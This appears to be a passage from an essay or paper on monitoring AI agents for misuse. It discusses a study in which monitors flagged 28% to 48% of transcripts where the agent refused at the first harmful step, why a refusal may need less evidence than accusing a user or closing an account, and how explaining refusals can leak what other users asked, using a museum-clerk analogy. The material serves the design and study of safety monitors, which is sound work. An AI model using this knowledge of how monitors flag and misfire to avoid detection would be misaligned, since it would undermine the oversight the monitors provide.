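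Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on what the rule holds fixed. Pramod and colleagues made versions of their harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. They count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful, and they warn that such flags could interrupt users or send their conversations to human reviewers. They are right under a rule about information or capability, but under a rule about intent, the request is evidence of intent even if the agent refused it, so a reviewer might reasonably want to see it.

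A company can reduce the harm from false alarms by requiring more evidence to accuse a user or close an account than to refuse a request. A refusal needs evidence only about what the answers would reveal together, while an accusation or account closure also needs evidence of intent. Suppose thirty schoolchildren visit the museum with a worksheet, and three of them ask about the painting's floor, wing and side. The class will share the answers, so under a rule about information the clerk should refuse the last question. But it would be absurd to ban the school, because none of the children has done anything wrong.

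Explaining a refusal becomes harder as the unit grows from one visitor to several. The clerk can tell a single visitor which earlier answers make the next one too revealing. If those answers went to two strangers, the same explanation would disclose what they had asked. An unexplained refusal may disclose it too, because a visitor who knows that the clerk normally answers questions about the side can infer that somebody else has been asking about the painting.
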